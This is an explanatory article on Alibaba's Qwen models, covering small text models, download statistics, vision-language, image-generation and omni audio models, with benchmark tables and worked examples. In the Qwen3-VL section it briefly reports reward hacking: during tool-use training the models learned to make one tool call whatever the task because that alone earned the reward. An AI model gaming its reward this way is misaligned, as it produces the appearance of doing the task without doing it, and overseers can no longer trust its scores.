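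Gemma 3 1B writes better stories than Qwen3-0.6B and follows instructions equally well. Their base models, which developers fine-tune, differ much more. Qwen3-0.6B-Base scores 52.8 on MMLU, while the Gemma base model scores 26.3, close to the score from guessing. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, Qwen scores 59.6 and Gemma scores 2.2. A developer who wants to train a small model for a particular task has a clear reason to prefer Qwen.

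### Phones, classification, draft models and software tests

Small models can run on a phone without an internet connection. litert-community's *Qwen3 0.6B*, a version for Android phones, takes up 586 MB. On the graphics processor of a Vivo X300 Pro, it processes input at 580 tokens per second and generates 21 tokens per second. At those speeds, it would take about 1.7 seconds to process a 1,000-token message and 4.8 seconds to write a 100-token summary. If the model first wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning, the user would wait another minute and a half.

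A larger 992 MB version uses the phone's neural processor and generates 36 tokens per second. runanywhere's *qwen3 0 6b HNPU* contains files for Hexagon neural processors, which are part of many Qualcomm phone chips.

Phone use barely shows in the download statistics. The Android version had 906 downloads in a month, and Hugging Face doesn't track downloads of the Hexagon version. Apps can also include their own copy of the model.

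Classification is a more typical business task. According to Hugging Face, models with hundreds of millions of parameters support search, tagging and document processing, and fine-tuning often quickly narrows the gap with larger models. A shop might fine-tune Qwen3-0.6B to sort emails into complaints, orders and questions, which requires neither broad knowledge nor good prose. Qwen3-0.6B needs about 1.2 billion calculations per token, compared with 64 billion for Qwen3-32B, so the same hardware could sort roughly 50 times as many emails. The Hugging Face page for Qwen3-0.6B's Hexagon version lists 1,189 fine-tuned versions of the model.

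Small models can also speed up large ones, through a method called speculative decoding. A separate draft model does the job of the extra module in Qwen3-Next and proposes several tokens for the large model to check in one pass. The large model keeps the proposals up to the first one it rejects and supplies the next token itself. With *k* proposals and a probability *a* that it accepts each one, the average number of tokens per pass is:

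1 + a + a² + … + aᵏ

With four proposed tokens and an acceptance probability of 0.8, the large model yields an average of 3.36 tokens per pass instead of one. The speedup is smaller than that because the draft model also takes time to run. Qwen3-0.6B works well as the draft model for Qwen3-32B because the two share a vocabulary and the smaller model needs little additional memory.

Software tests are probably the largest source of repeated downloads. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, give the example of vLLM, a program for running language models on servers. Its automatic tests download OPT-125M, an old Meta model that few people still use. A repository named *Qwen3-0.6B (CI source mirror)* exists only to supply copies of Qwen3-0.6B to such tests. ("CI" stands for continuous integration, the practice of testing software automatically after every change.)

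### Qwen3-Embedding

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions, even if they have no words in common. For example, the vector for a help page titled "Recovering access to your account" should be close to the vector for the question "How do I reset my password?"

Software usually measures the similarity of two vectors *a* and *b* by the cosine of the angle between them:

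similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. If the question has the vector (0.8, 0.6) and the help page (0.6, 0.8), the similarity is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. A page about delivery times with the vector (−0.6, 0.8) has a similarity of 0, so the search engine lists the help page first. It can compute the vectors of all its pages in advance, so it only has to compute the question's vector when a user searches.

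Alibaba released Qwen3-Embedding in June 2025 in three sizes, 0.6B, 4B and 8B, each built on the Qwen3 model of the same size. It also released Qwen3-Reranker models, which process a question together with each of the top search results and reorder the results by relevance. Reranking is more accurate than comparing embedding vectors but too slow to run on a whole collection. Companies often pass the retrieved passages to a language model, which uses them to write an answer.

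Lambert and Brand's totals for Qwen do not include these models.

### How far small size explains the lead

A simple explanation for Qwen's lead is that Alibaba releases many small models, and small models get more downloads. Small models dominate downloads partly because there are more of them. In January 2026, Lambert compared the ten most downloaded models in each size class and found that the median model from 1B to 9B had only about four times the downloads of the median model above 100B. Hugging Face repeated this finding in its spring report.

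The factor of four is not fixed, however. In Lambert and Brand's lists from May, the median models of the 1–5B and 7–9B classes have between 5 and 13 times the downloads of those in the two classes above 100B. Age seems to explain much of the difference, as the download thresholds behind the Relative Adoption Metric (RAM) show. Dividing a model's downloads by its RAM score gives the threshold for its size and age. (The January version of RAM used the median of the ten leading models instead of the tenth-highest count.)

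| Time since release | 1–5B | 10–50B | 100–250B | Over 250B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 24,000 | 79,000 | 22,000 | 61,000 |
| 30 days | 500,000 | 620,000 | 210,000 | 220,000 |
| 60 days | 1.5M | 1.5M | 0.5M | 0.7M |
| Tenth place by lifetime total | 39.4M | 15.5M | 3.5M | 3.8M |

In the first week, small models have no advantage over the largest ones. After 60 days, the threshold for the 1–5B class is two to three times as high as the thresholds for the classes above 100B, and by lifetime total it is about ten times as high. The last row mixes models of different ages, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. But the pattern is consistent with programs continuing to load small models long after people have lost interest in the release.

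Qwen's main rivals also get most of their downloads from small models, so small size alone can't explain its lead. In the May lists, models below 10B parameters account for 88% of Qwen's downloads (1,159 million) and 80% of Meta's (431 million). Most of the gap in downloads comes from the number of models. Qwen has 15 of this size on the lists and Meta has seven, while Qwen's average of 77 million downloads per model is only about a quarter higher than Meta's 62 million.

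Small models alone don't explain Qwen's lead. Google's downloads in 2026 came almost entirely from models below 70B parameters, according to 华尔街见闻, yet Qwen had nearly five times as many downloads in total. Meta had fewer downloads than Google, even though models above 70B made up only 9% of them.

In the top-ten lists for models above 10B parameters, Qwen has 158 million downloads, and OpenAI and Meta have about 106 million each. Qwen would still be ahead without its small models, but its lead over Meta would shrink from a factor of 2.5 to 1.5. OpenAI reached its total with just two models. These sums are approximate because the lists leave out every model below tenth place in each size class.

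Repeated downloads probably inflate the lead as well. Hugging Face users downloaded about 39.6 million Qwen files a month in GGUF, the format for personal computers, nearly twice as many as for Google's Gemma and more than five times as many as for Meta's Llama. In total downloads for 2026, Qwen had 4.9 times as many as Google and 9 times as many as Meta. If automated tests download GGUF files less often than other formats, as seems likely, Qwen's lead among people who run models on their own computers is about half as large as the totals suggest.

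Longpre and colleagues removed repeat downloads by counting no more than one download per user per day. By this count, among models of all kinds created between August 2024 and August 2025, DeepSeek's account received 9.6% of downloads and Qwen's received 4.6%. The lmstudio-community account had the largest share, 16.4%. It repackages other developers' models, including Qwen's, for a desktop program. Praas and colleagues note that users of this program need to download a model only once.

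The ten most downloaded models in this count included compressed versions of two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, both in a format for phones and web browsers. But DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, came first. With repeats excluded, Qwen fell behind DeepSeek, at least for the year to August 2025. Qwen's lead over Meta held up better. Meta's account was not among the top ten developers, although the count left out Llama 3.1, which came out a few days too early.

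## Vision models: Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and Qwen-Image

Lambert and Brand's May 2026 lists include seven of Qwen's vision-language models, which take images or video as well as text. Together the seven had about 395 million downloads, 30% of the Qwen total on those lists. One small model, Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, accounted for more than half of the 395 million.

The line began with Qwen-VL in 2023. Qwen2-VL followed in 2024 in 2B, 7B and 72B sizes. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-VL in January 2025 in 3B, 7B and 72B sizes and later added a 32B model. The first Qwen3-VL models came out in September 2025. Omni models, which also handle speech, are a separate line.

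### From a photographed invoice to an answer

Suppose a bookkeeper photographs an invoice and asks Qwen2.5-VL-7B for the invoice number and the total. The photo measures 1,240 × 1,754 pixels, the size of an A4 page scanned at 150 dots per inch. The steps below follow the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

1. The software resizes each side to a multiple of 28 pixels. Rounding to the nearest multiple gives 1,232 × 1,764.
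2. It cuts the image into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, 88 across and 126 down, or 11,088 in total. Each patch is about as large as one printed digit.
3. The vision encoder, a Transformer with 32 layers, turns each patch into a vector of 1,280 numbers. Attention combines information from different patches, which helps when a digit lies across two of them.
4. A small network, the merger, joins each square of four neighbouring patches (4 × 1,280 = 5,120 numbers) and converts it into one vector of 3,584 numbers. Word tokens in the 7B model have vectors of the same length, so the language model can process both together. The merged vectors are the visual tokens.
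5. The language model receives the visual tokens and the question, and writes the answer one token at a time.

Each visual token covers 28 × 28 pixels, so the invoice needs:

(1,232 / 28) × (1,764 / 28) = 44 × 63 = 2,772 visual tokens

*Qwen2-VL* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) reports that an image of 224 × 224 pixels uses 66 tokens, made up of 8 × 8 = 64 visual tokens and two markers for the start and end of the image.

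Halving the width and height of the photo would cut the number of tokens to about a quarter, but each digit would be only about seven pixels high. The team trained Qwen2.5-VL on sequences of up to 32,768 tokens, enough for 11 pages at the original size.

To save time, Qwen2.5-VL's encoder compares patches only within windows of 8 × 8 patches in 28 of its 32 layers. For a page of 11,088 patches, this reduces the comparisons in each of those layers from about 123 million to about 0.7 million. The other four layers compare all patches with each other, so information can travel across the page.

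Older document software usually chains separate programs to analyse the layout, recognise the text, and read tables or charts. Qwen2.5-VL does all of this in one model. However, a language model can write a plausible but wrong digit where a photo is blurred, so a bookkeeper still needs a way to check the result.

### What Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL introduced

Like most vision-language models of its time, the first Qwen-VL scaled every image to a fixed size, which blurred small print on large pages. Qwen2-VL accepts images at close to their native resolution and uses more tokens for larger ones. All three Qwen2-VL models use the same 675-million-parameter vision encoder, so encoding an image takes as much computation in the 2B model as in the 72B.

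Qwen2-VL also encodes positions differently from its predecessor. Multimodal rotary position embedding (M-RoPE) gives every token three position numbers, for time, height and width. A text token needs only one, so its three numbers are equal. Suppose the text before the invoice ends at position 9. The visual tokens then all have time 10, while their heights run from 10 to 72 and their widths from 10 to 53. The question after the image starts at 73. If the model numbered the visual tokens one by one, the question would start at 2,782. Smaller numbers help the model handle inputs longer than those in its training.

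In a video, the time number rises from frame to frame. Qwen2-VL based it on the frame count, so the same ten seconds spanned a wider range of numbers if the software sampled more frames per second. Qwen2.5-VL ties the number to actual time, which helps the model identify when something happens and how fast.

Long videos still lose a lot of detail. In its tests of Qwen2.5-VL, the team capped each video at 768 frames and 24,576 tokens. The encoder processes frames in pairs, so a video that uses all 768 frames gets 64 tokens per pair, as many as one 224 × 224-pixel image. For a one-hour film, this means one small frame every 4.7 seconds.

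Both generations can also locate objects in an image. Qwen2-VL gives positions on a scale from 0 to 1,000, whatever the size of the image, while Qwen2.5-VL uses actual pixels. The team argued that the model learns the real size of things from pixel coordinates. For the invoice, Qwen2.5-VL can return the total and the corners of a box around it, so the bookkeeper's software can highlight it in the photo. It can also convert a whole page into HTML, the format of web pages, with coordinates for each paragraph, table, chart or formula.

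Coordinates also make screen control possible. The model receives a screenshot and a list of permitted actions, such as tapping a point or typing text. It chooses an action, other software carries it out, and the model receives a new screenshot. Wang and colleagues give the example of a request to find a pizza restaurant. The model first returns to the phone's home screen, then looks for the map application and taps its icon.

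For Qwen2.5-VL, the team trained a new vision encoder from scratch and increased the pretraining data to 4.1 trillion tokens. The team lists 1.2 trillion tokens for Qwen2-VL, although Wang and colleagues had reported 1.4 trillion.

### How well Qwen2.5-VL reads documents

The table shows the Qwen team's own results, in percent. DocVQA contains questions about scanned documents, InfoVQA about infographics and ChartQA about charts. OCRBench tests text recognition, and MMMU contains university-level problems with images.

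| Test | 3B | 7B | 72B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA | 93.9 | 95.7 | 96.4 | 91.1 | 95.2 |
| InfoVQA | 77.1 | 82.6 | 87.3 | 80.7 | 74.3 |
| ChartQA | 84.0 | 87.3 | 89.5 | 86.7 | 90.8 |
| OCRBench | 79.7 | 86.4 | 88.5 | 73.6 | 78.8 |
| MMMU | 53.1 | 58.6 | 70.2 | 69.1 | 68.3 |

The 3B model scores 2.5 points below the 72B on DocVQA and 17 points below it on MMMU. Reading a value from a page takes little general knowledge, so a company that processes invoices gains little from a large model.

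Qwen2.5-VL's largest gain in screen control was in finding the right button. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 43.6 on ScreenSpot Pro, up from 1.6 for Qwen2-VL-72B. It still failed most whole tasks, succeeding in 35% on AndroidWorld, which uses phone applications, and 8.8% on OSWorld, which uses desktop computers. Claude reached 14.9% on OSWorld. Qwen2.5-VL-72B also trailed the specialised detector Grounding DINO at finding objects in photos, scoring 43.1 against 55.0 on the ODinW test.

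Training on images did not noticeably weaken Qwen2.5-VL-72B's language skills. It scored 71.2 on MMLU-Pro and 83.0 on MATH, compared with 71.1 and 83.1 for the text-only Qwen2.5-72B.

### What changed in Qwen3-VL

Alibaba released the Qwen3-VL flagship, 235B-A22B, on 23 September 2025. Its files take up 471 GB (Willison, *Qwen3-VL*). Smaller models followed, and the finished family has four dense models (2B, 4B, 8B and 32B) and two MoE models (30B-A3B and 235B-A22B). Each comes in separate Instruct and Thinking versions, all under Apache 2.0. The context window is 262,144 tokens, eight times the length of the longest sequences used to train Qwen2.5-VL.

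*Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Bai, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes three changes to the architecture:

- Rotary embeddings use fast rotations to distinguish neighbouring positions and slow ones for distant positions. The earlier models gave time, height and width separate blocks of rotation speeds, so none of the three had the full range. Qwen3-VL distributes the speeds evenly among them, which helps with long videos.
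- Earlier models passed on only the output of the encoder's last layer. Qwen3-VL also takes features from three different levels of the encoder and adds them to the visual tokens in the first three layers of the language model. This method, DeepStack, preserves fine detail without increasing the number of tokens.
- Times in a video are now ordinary text, such as "3.0 seconds", in front of each group of frames. Tying position numbers to real time had produced very large, widely spaced numbers in long videos, and it required training videos at many frame rates.

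The team tested DeepStack on a 15B MoE model trained on 200 billion tokens. The average over 11 tests rose from 74.7 to 76.0, with gains of 2.3 points on InfoVQA and 1.6 on DocVQA. These gains are modest, but they appear where expected, in tests with small print.

Qwen3-VL also returned to coordinates from 0 to 1,000, because they are less sensitive to image size and easier for other software to use. This reverses the argument for pixel coordinates in Qwen2.5-VL, and the published component tests do not compare the two coordinate systems. Developers who replace the older model have to convert the output. The horizontal centre of the invoice photo is 616 in pixels but 500 on the new scale, so software that still expects pixels would draw its boxes in the wrong place.

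The next table compares Instruct models with the largest model of the previous generation and with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was limited to 128 tokens of reasoning. MathVista contains math problems with images, and LVBench contains questions about long videos.

| Test | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Qwen3-VL-2B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA | 96.4 | 93.3 | 96.1 | 97.1 | 94.0 |
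| InfoVQA | 87.3 | 72.4 | 83.1 | 89.2 | 82.9 |
| OCRBench | 88.5 | 85.8 | 89.6 | 92.0 | 87.2 |
| MMMU | 70.2 | 53.4 | 69.6 | 78.7 | 80.9 |
| MathVista | 74.8 | 61.3 | 77.2 | 84.9 | 77.7 |
| LVBench | 47.3 | 47.4 | 58.0 | 67.7 | 69.0 |

The 8B Qwen3-VL roughly matches the 72B Qwen2.5-VL, which needs nine times as much memory. Part of the gain on LVBench comes from raising the limit from 768 to 2,048 frames per video, while Gemini received only 512.

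Some scores of competing models look doubtful. GPT-5 with full reasoning gets 59.7 on ChartQA, although the Qwen team had reported 86.7 for the older GPT-4o. The drop more likely comes from different prompts or different rules for accepting answers than from a real decline, so Qwen's large lead on that test is weak evidence that its model is better.

Reasoning helps the models solve problems but not read text. The 2B Thinking model scores 61.4 on MMMU, eight points more than the Instruct version, but 79.2 on OCRBench, 6.6 points less. Tools help the models find small details in large images. On V*, which tests this skill, the 8B Instruct model scored 90.1 with tools, while the 235B Thinking model scored 85.9 without them. During tool-use training, models learned to make a single tool call regardless of the task, because that was enough to earn the reward, so the team added a reward for making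 a suitable number of calls.

The flagship also found a single inserted frame in every test video of up to 30 minutes, and 99.5% of the time in videos of about two hours. This shows it can locate one conspicuous image, which is much easier than following a plot. Screen control improved more clearly, with the 32B Thinking model completing 41.0% of OSWorld tasks and 63.7% of AndroidWorld tasks.

### Why Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct has 206.8 million downloads

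By 23 May 2026, this model had more downloads than any other on Lambert and Brand's lists. Alibaba had uploaded it only in October 2025, and it averaged nearly a million downloads a day from then on. Lambert and Brand do not explain why it was downloaded so often.

Bulk document processing is one possible explanation for the model's downloads. The model reads documents almost as well as much larger ones, and its files total only 4.27 GB. One user, who keeps an unmodified copy on Hugging Face, uses it to extract fields from invoices, forms and statements, and calls it "small enough to serve cheaply at volume" in *Qwen3 VL 2B Instruct*. This is only one example, and downloads of the copy don't count toward the official model's total.

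Reading more invoices with the model does not add downloads. For document processing to produce a million downloads a day, it would take something like 2,000 companies each starting 500 new machines daily, with every machine loading the model from Hugging Face. Document processing might explain why people chose this model, but automated loading would still be needed to explain the number of downloads.

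The evidence for automated requests is stronger, though indirect. The 2B is the smallest model with the Qwen3-VL architecture, so it is the obvious choice for software tests. The 4B reads documents better, scores 14 points higher on MMMU and has the same licence. But it is not in the top ten of its size class, so it had fewer than 39.4 million downloads, less than a fifth of the 2B's total. The 8B had fewer than 30.2 million. Users who want the lowest cost would also prefer the 2B, but such a large gap is more consistent with automated testing.

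Signs of human interest are weak by comparison. In May 2026, *image text to text models*, a page in the model directory aiappdex, listed 186.9 million downloads for the 2B but only 386 likes. In autumn 2025, Hugging Face's *Qwen3-VL* collection showed 333 likes for the 235B Instruct model, which had just 132,000 downloads. LM Studio, a desktop program for running models locally, shows 938,900 downloads on its *Qwen3 VL 2B* page. Ollama, a similar program, shows 2.8 million, possibly for all sizes together. These figures make it unlikely that people running the model on their own computers account for much of the total, but they don't rule out heavy use on company servers.

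Qwen had little competition from other small vision models. No other developer has a vision-language model among the top ten models with 1B to 5B parameters. DeepSeek-OCR, a 3B model for reading documents, had a stronger launch than Qwen3.5-4B but only 21.4 million downloads after 180 days. The Qwen team compared its small models with OpenAI's closed GPT-5 nano, so its report gives no evidence that they are better than other small open-weight models.

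Weak rivals cannot explain the high download total either. Qwen2.5-VL-3B faced similar competition, scores slightly higher on DocVQA and came out nine months earlier, but had only 80 million downloads. Its non-commercial licence may account for some of the difference.

The most likely main cause is therefore automated loading by test systems or by companies that start many short-lived servers. Only Hugging Face's request logs could separate the two. The total would include any surge, because Lambert and Brand had stopped filtering out spikes by then. But Qwen would still lead without Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, with 2.1 times Meta's downloads on the May lists instead of 2.5 times.

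### Qwen-Image

Qwen-Image, released in August 2025, creates images from text and edits existing ones, so Lambert and Brand's count excludes it. It is a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and improves the whole image in repeated steps rather than producing one token after another. According to *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), it has three parts. Qwen2.5-VL, with its parameters unchanged, converts the user's request into vectors. A 20B Transformer uses these vectors to guide the removal of noise. A variational autoencoder (VAE) translates between pixels and the compressed form of the image in which the Transformer works.

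Qwen-Image's VAE reduces each side of a 1,024 × 1,024 pixel image by a factor of eight, giving a 128 × 128 grid, and stores 16 numbers at each grid point. This turns 3.1 million colour values into 262,144 numbers, a twelfth as many. The Transformer groups the grid points into 2 × 2 squares, so it processes 64 × 64 = 4,096 image tokens. At 16 bits, the 20B Transformer and the 7B version of Qwen2.5-VL together need at least 54 GB of memory, far more than most of the small models behind Qwen's download lead.

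Qwen-Image processes a photo twice to edit it. Qwen2.5-VL extracts what the picture shows, and the VAE preserves its visual details. If a user asks for a different hair colour, Qwen2.5-VL helps the model find the hair, and the VAE helps it leave the face unchanged.

The team focused on making text in images legible, especially Chinese text, which uses thousands of characters, many of them rare. Training started with images without text, then moved to single words and finally to whole paragraphs. About 5% of the training images contained text the team had inserted with software. The team excluded images made by other AI models because they often contain distorted text.

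The team reports that Qwen-Image beat existing models by a wide margin at rendering Chinese text. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) includes side-by-side examples in which only Qwen-Image-2.0, the successor, writes a long Chinese text almost without errors. The developers chose these examples, so the examples show what the model can do but not how often it succeeds.

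## Audio and omni models

Alibaba released Qwen-Audio in late 2023 and replaced it with Qwen2-Audio in August 2024. Qwen-Audio gives text answers to questions about recordings. The 2025 omni models, Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni, also accept images and video and can answer in speech.

### How sound enters a language model

Suppose someone makes a ten-second recording of typing on a keyboard that ends with the spoken question "What is this sound?" A system that first transcribes the speech would pass on the question but lose the typing. Qwen2-Audio processes the sound itself. Chu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report*, describe the steps:

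1. The software converts the recording to 16,000 measurements per second, so ten seconds become 160,000 numbers.
2. It turns these into a mel-spectrogram, a table of how strong each pitch is at each moment. Every 10 milliseconds, it takes a slice of sound 25 milliseconds long and measures the energy in 128 frequency bands. The result has about 1,000 columns and 128 rows.
3. An audio encoder, which the team adapted from OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper-large-v3, turns the columns into vectors and shortens the sequence to a quarter of its length. Each vector now covers about 40 milliseconds, so the recording becomes 250 vectors, or audio tokens.
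4. The language model processes the audio tokens along with any written text and writes its answer.

A minute of speech takes 1,500 audio tokens. At 150 words a minute, its transcript would take about 200 text tokens, so audio fills the context window much faster than text.

Training is ordinary next-token prediction, except that the model also has the recording *a* when it predicts each text token *xₜ*. The aim is to raise this probability:

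P( xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, Encoder(a) )

The text may be a transcript, a translation or a description of the sound. The first Qwen-Audio marked each kind of task with tags. Qwen2-Audio uses requests in ordinary language instead, which Chu and colleagues found made it better at following instructions. Despite its name, Qwen2-Audio is built on the first-generation language model Qwen-7B. It has 8.2 billion parameters, including the encoder.

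The usual measure of transcription is the word error rate (WER), which adds up the words a system replaces (*S*), leaves out (*D*) and inserts (*I*), and divides by the number of words spoken (*N*):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

On the clean part of LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, Qwen2-Audio had a word error rate of 1.6%, compared with 2.0% for Qwen-Audio. AIR-Bench tests conversation about recordings, with GPT-4 rating the answers from 0 to 10. Qwen2-Audio scored 6.79 for music, up from Qwen-Audio's 5.52, but barely improved on everyday sounds (6.95 to 6.99). Qwen2-Audio also beat Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in all four categories, although Gemini's safety filter blocked about a fifth of the samples, so the two models did not answer quite the same questions.

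### Qwen2.5-Omni: the Thinker and the Talker

The Qwen team released Qwen2.5-Omni on 27 March 2025 (Willison, 2025, *Qwen2.5 Omni*). It was the first Qwen model to produce speech as well as text. Training one network to do both can make the two tasks interfere with each other, so the team split the work between the Thinker, a language model that writes the answer, and the Talker, a smaller model that turns it into speech.

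Suppose a cook films a pan for four seconds and asks aloud whether the onions are done. *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* explains what happens next:

1. The audio encoder processes the sound in two-second blocks, so the model can start on the first block while the cook is still speaking.
2. Video frames get time numbers based on actual time, as in Qwen2.5-VL, and audio tokens now get them too. The number rises by one every 40 milliseconds, so a frame from one second into the video and the sound from that moment both get the number 25. This method, TMRoPE, keeps picture and sound aligned.
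3. The software puts the frames from the first two seconds before the 50 audio tokens from the same period. The frames and sound of the next two seconds follow in the same order.
4. The Thinker writes the answer one text token at a time.
5. The Talker receives each text token along with the Thinker's internal vectors and produces speech tokens. The vectors help it choose a suitable tone before the sentence is complete. It also needs the text, because words with similar meanings, such as "sofa" and "couch", can have similar vectors but sound different.
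6. A diffusion model turns the speech tokens into a spectrogram, and another network turns the spectrogram into sound.

The diffusion model works on short blocks of speech tokens. For each block, it uses the two previous blocks and the next one, so it can produce the first sound once the Talker has finished two blocks, while the Thinker is still generating the rest of the answer.

The Talker's training recordings contained mispronunciations and wrong labels. To correct for them, the team used direct preference optimization on pairs of good and bad recordings of the same text, ranked by word errors and misplaced pauses. On the hardest part of a speech synthesis test, the word error rate fell from 7.97% to 6.54%.

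The team also tested whether the model answers spoken questions as well as typed ones, by converting written tests into speech:

| Test | Qwen2-7B, typed | Qwen2-Audio, spoken | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, spoken |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 69.3 | 33.2 | 65.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 82.3 | 18.4 | 85.4 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 53.3 | 15.6 | 41.7 |

According to *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025), Qwen2.5-Omni handles spoken questions almost as well as Qwen2-7B handles typed ones. The comparison favours Qwen2.5-Omni because it uses a newer language model, and the test leaves out the roughly 10% of questions that don't suit speech. Qwen2.5-Omni's own score on typed GSM8K questions, 88.7, is a fairer reference and suggests that speech lowers its mathematics score by about three points. The gap between spoken and typed results remained large for following instructions.

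Adding sound and images also came with weaker text performance. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored below Qwen2.5-7B on all ten text tests, with 47.0 against 56.3 on MMLU-Pro and 71.5 against 75.5 on MATH. It roughly matched Qwen2.5-VL-7B on images, scoring 95.2 against 95.7 on DocVQA.

Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's best-known result is less certain. The Qwen team reported 56.1% on OmniBench, which combines images, sound and text, compared with 42.9% for the best rival. *ThinkOmni* (2026), a paper on adding a text model's reasoning to omni models, lists only 42.1% for the Qwen model, which would erase the lead. The test setups may differ, and *ThinkOmni*'s scores for the model aren't always lower than the Qwen team's. On MMAU, a test of reasoning about audio, *ThinkOmni* lists 71.5, while the Qwen team later gave 65.5.

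### What Qwen3-Omni changed

Alibaba released Qwen3-Omni in September 2025 as three 30B-A3B models under Apache 2.0. The Instruct model can generate speech, the Thinking model outputs only text, and the Captioner generates text descriptions of recordings.

According to *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), the Thinker and the Talker both became mixture-of-experts models, and the Talker uses 0.3 billion of its 3 billion parameters per token. The team replaced Whisper with its own audio encoder, trained on 20 million hours of sound. Each audio token now covers 80 milliseconds, so 40 minutes of audio take 30,000 tokens and just fit into the longest training sequences of 32,768 tokens.

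The Talker still receives the answer's text but no longer receives the Thinker's vectors for it, so other software can check or change the text before the Talker speaks it. For example, a company could remove a customer's account number from the answer.

Qwen3-Omni gains the most speed from a change to its speech tokens. It describes each 80 milliseconds of speech with several codes. The first gives a rough version, and each later one corrects the remaining error. If the sound were the single number 7.3, the first code might stand for 7, the second for 0.2 and the third for 0.1. The Talker predicts the first code and a small module adds the others. A light convolutional network then produces the audio. It needs only earlier sound, so the model no longer has to wait for a second block.

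The next table shows the team's estimates, in milliseconds, of the time until the first sound. The steps add up to the total for audio input.

| Step | 1 request | 4 at once | 6 at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the last piece of input | 72 | 94 | 100 |
| First token from the Thinker | 88 | 468 | 673 |
| First token from the Talker | 57 | 145 | 376 |
| Remaining codes | 14 | 16 | 18 |
| Conversion to sound | 3 | 5 | 5 |
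| Total, audio input | 234 | 728 | 1,172 |
| Total, video input | 547 | 1,517 | 2,284 |

The widely quoted delay of 234 milliseconds is a theoretical figure for a single request. *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* states that the delays in the Thinker and Talker "remain largely unaffected under high concurrency", but its own figures show the Thinker's delay growing more than sevenfold as concurrent requests rise from one to six. Once speech has started, it should play without gaps, because the model produces one second of speech in 0.47 seconds with one request and 0.66 seconds with six.

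Running the model requires expensive hardware. Qwen's model page lists a minimum of 78.85 GB of GPU memory for a 15-second video at 16-bit precision and 144.81 GB for a two-minute video. Switching off the Talker saves about 10 GB.

### Languages and audio scores

Qwen3-Omni handles 119 languages in writing, understands speech in 19 and speaks 10. A user can ask a question aloud in Arabic, Turkish or Thai but has to read the answer in that language, because the Talker doesn't speak any of the three. Speech covers fewer languages partly because about 80% of the encoder's training data was Chinese and English speech with machine-made transcripts, and only 10% was speech in other languages.

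The table compares the downloadable models with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The first three rows give word error rates in percent, so lower is better. VoiceBench tests answers to spoken requests.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Qwen3-Omni Instruct | Qwen3-Omni Thinking | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, clean | 1.74 | 1.22 | 2.22 | 2.89 |
| LibriSpeech, difficult | 3.45 | 2.48 | 4.38 | 3.56 |
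| Fleurs, 19 languages | 14.04 | 5.33 | 8.63 | 5.55 |
| VoiceBench | 73.6 | 85.5 | 88.8 | 89.6 |
| MMAU | 65.5 | 77.5 | 75.4 | 77.4 |

Progress was greatest in languages other than Chinese and English, where Qwen2.5-Omni had been weak. OpenAI's GPT-4o-Transcribe still did better on Fleurs, with an error rate of 4.48%. Reasoning improves answers to spoken questions but makes transcription worse, much as it lowered Qwen3-VL's scores for reading text in images. The team suspects that reasoning adds invented content in tasks that mainly require accurate perception.

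### Text and image skills after adding audio

The Qwen team claims that Qwen3-Omni handles text and images no worse than Qwen models of the same size that lack audio. To test this, it trained three 30B-A3B base models: one for text, one for text and images, and one omni model. The omni model trained on the same text and image data as the others, with the same computation for each, plus audio and video with sound.

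The omni model scored higher than the text model on seven of 13 text tests, tied on one, and scored lower on five, by at most one point. It beat the vision model on nine of 12 image and video tests and scored lower on three, with losses of about two points on RealWorldQA and MVBench. This is good evidence that adding audio does not have to weaken a base model, although the team tested only one model size.

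The finished models support the claim less well. Qwen3-Omni Instruct scored below the text-only Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 on 10 of 11 text tests. It scored 76.0 against 90.0 on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, and 80.6 against 86.0 in creative writing. The Thinking version trailed its text-only counterpart on 11 of 12 tests and scored 11 points lower on the AIME 2025 mathematics exam. The cause could be the different post-training rather than the audio, but a developer who chooses the omni version still gets weaker text skills.

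### The later omni models

Alibaba launched its next omni models, Qwen3.5-Omni, in spring 2026 without releasing their weights. *Qwen3.5-Omni Debuts as Alibaba’s Most Advanced Multimodal AI Model Yet* (Abdullahi, 2026) lists the three sizes as Plus, Flash and Light. Developers can use them only through Alibaba's cloud service.

According to *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), Qwen3.5-Omni understands speech in 74 languages and 39 Chinese dialects and speaks 29 languages and seven dialects, although the report's abstract still gives ten languages for speech. Each audio token covers 160 milliseconds, so ten hours of audio take 225,000 tokens, which fit in the context window.

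A new rule also stops the Talker's speech from running ahead of the text, a problem that had caused skipped words and misread numbers. If a complete answer has 20 text tokens and 100 speech tokens, the ratio is five speech tokens per text token, so after four text tokens the Talker can have produced at most 20 speech tokens. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus trailed its text-only counterpart on 12 of 14 tests, but usually by less than three points.

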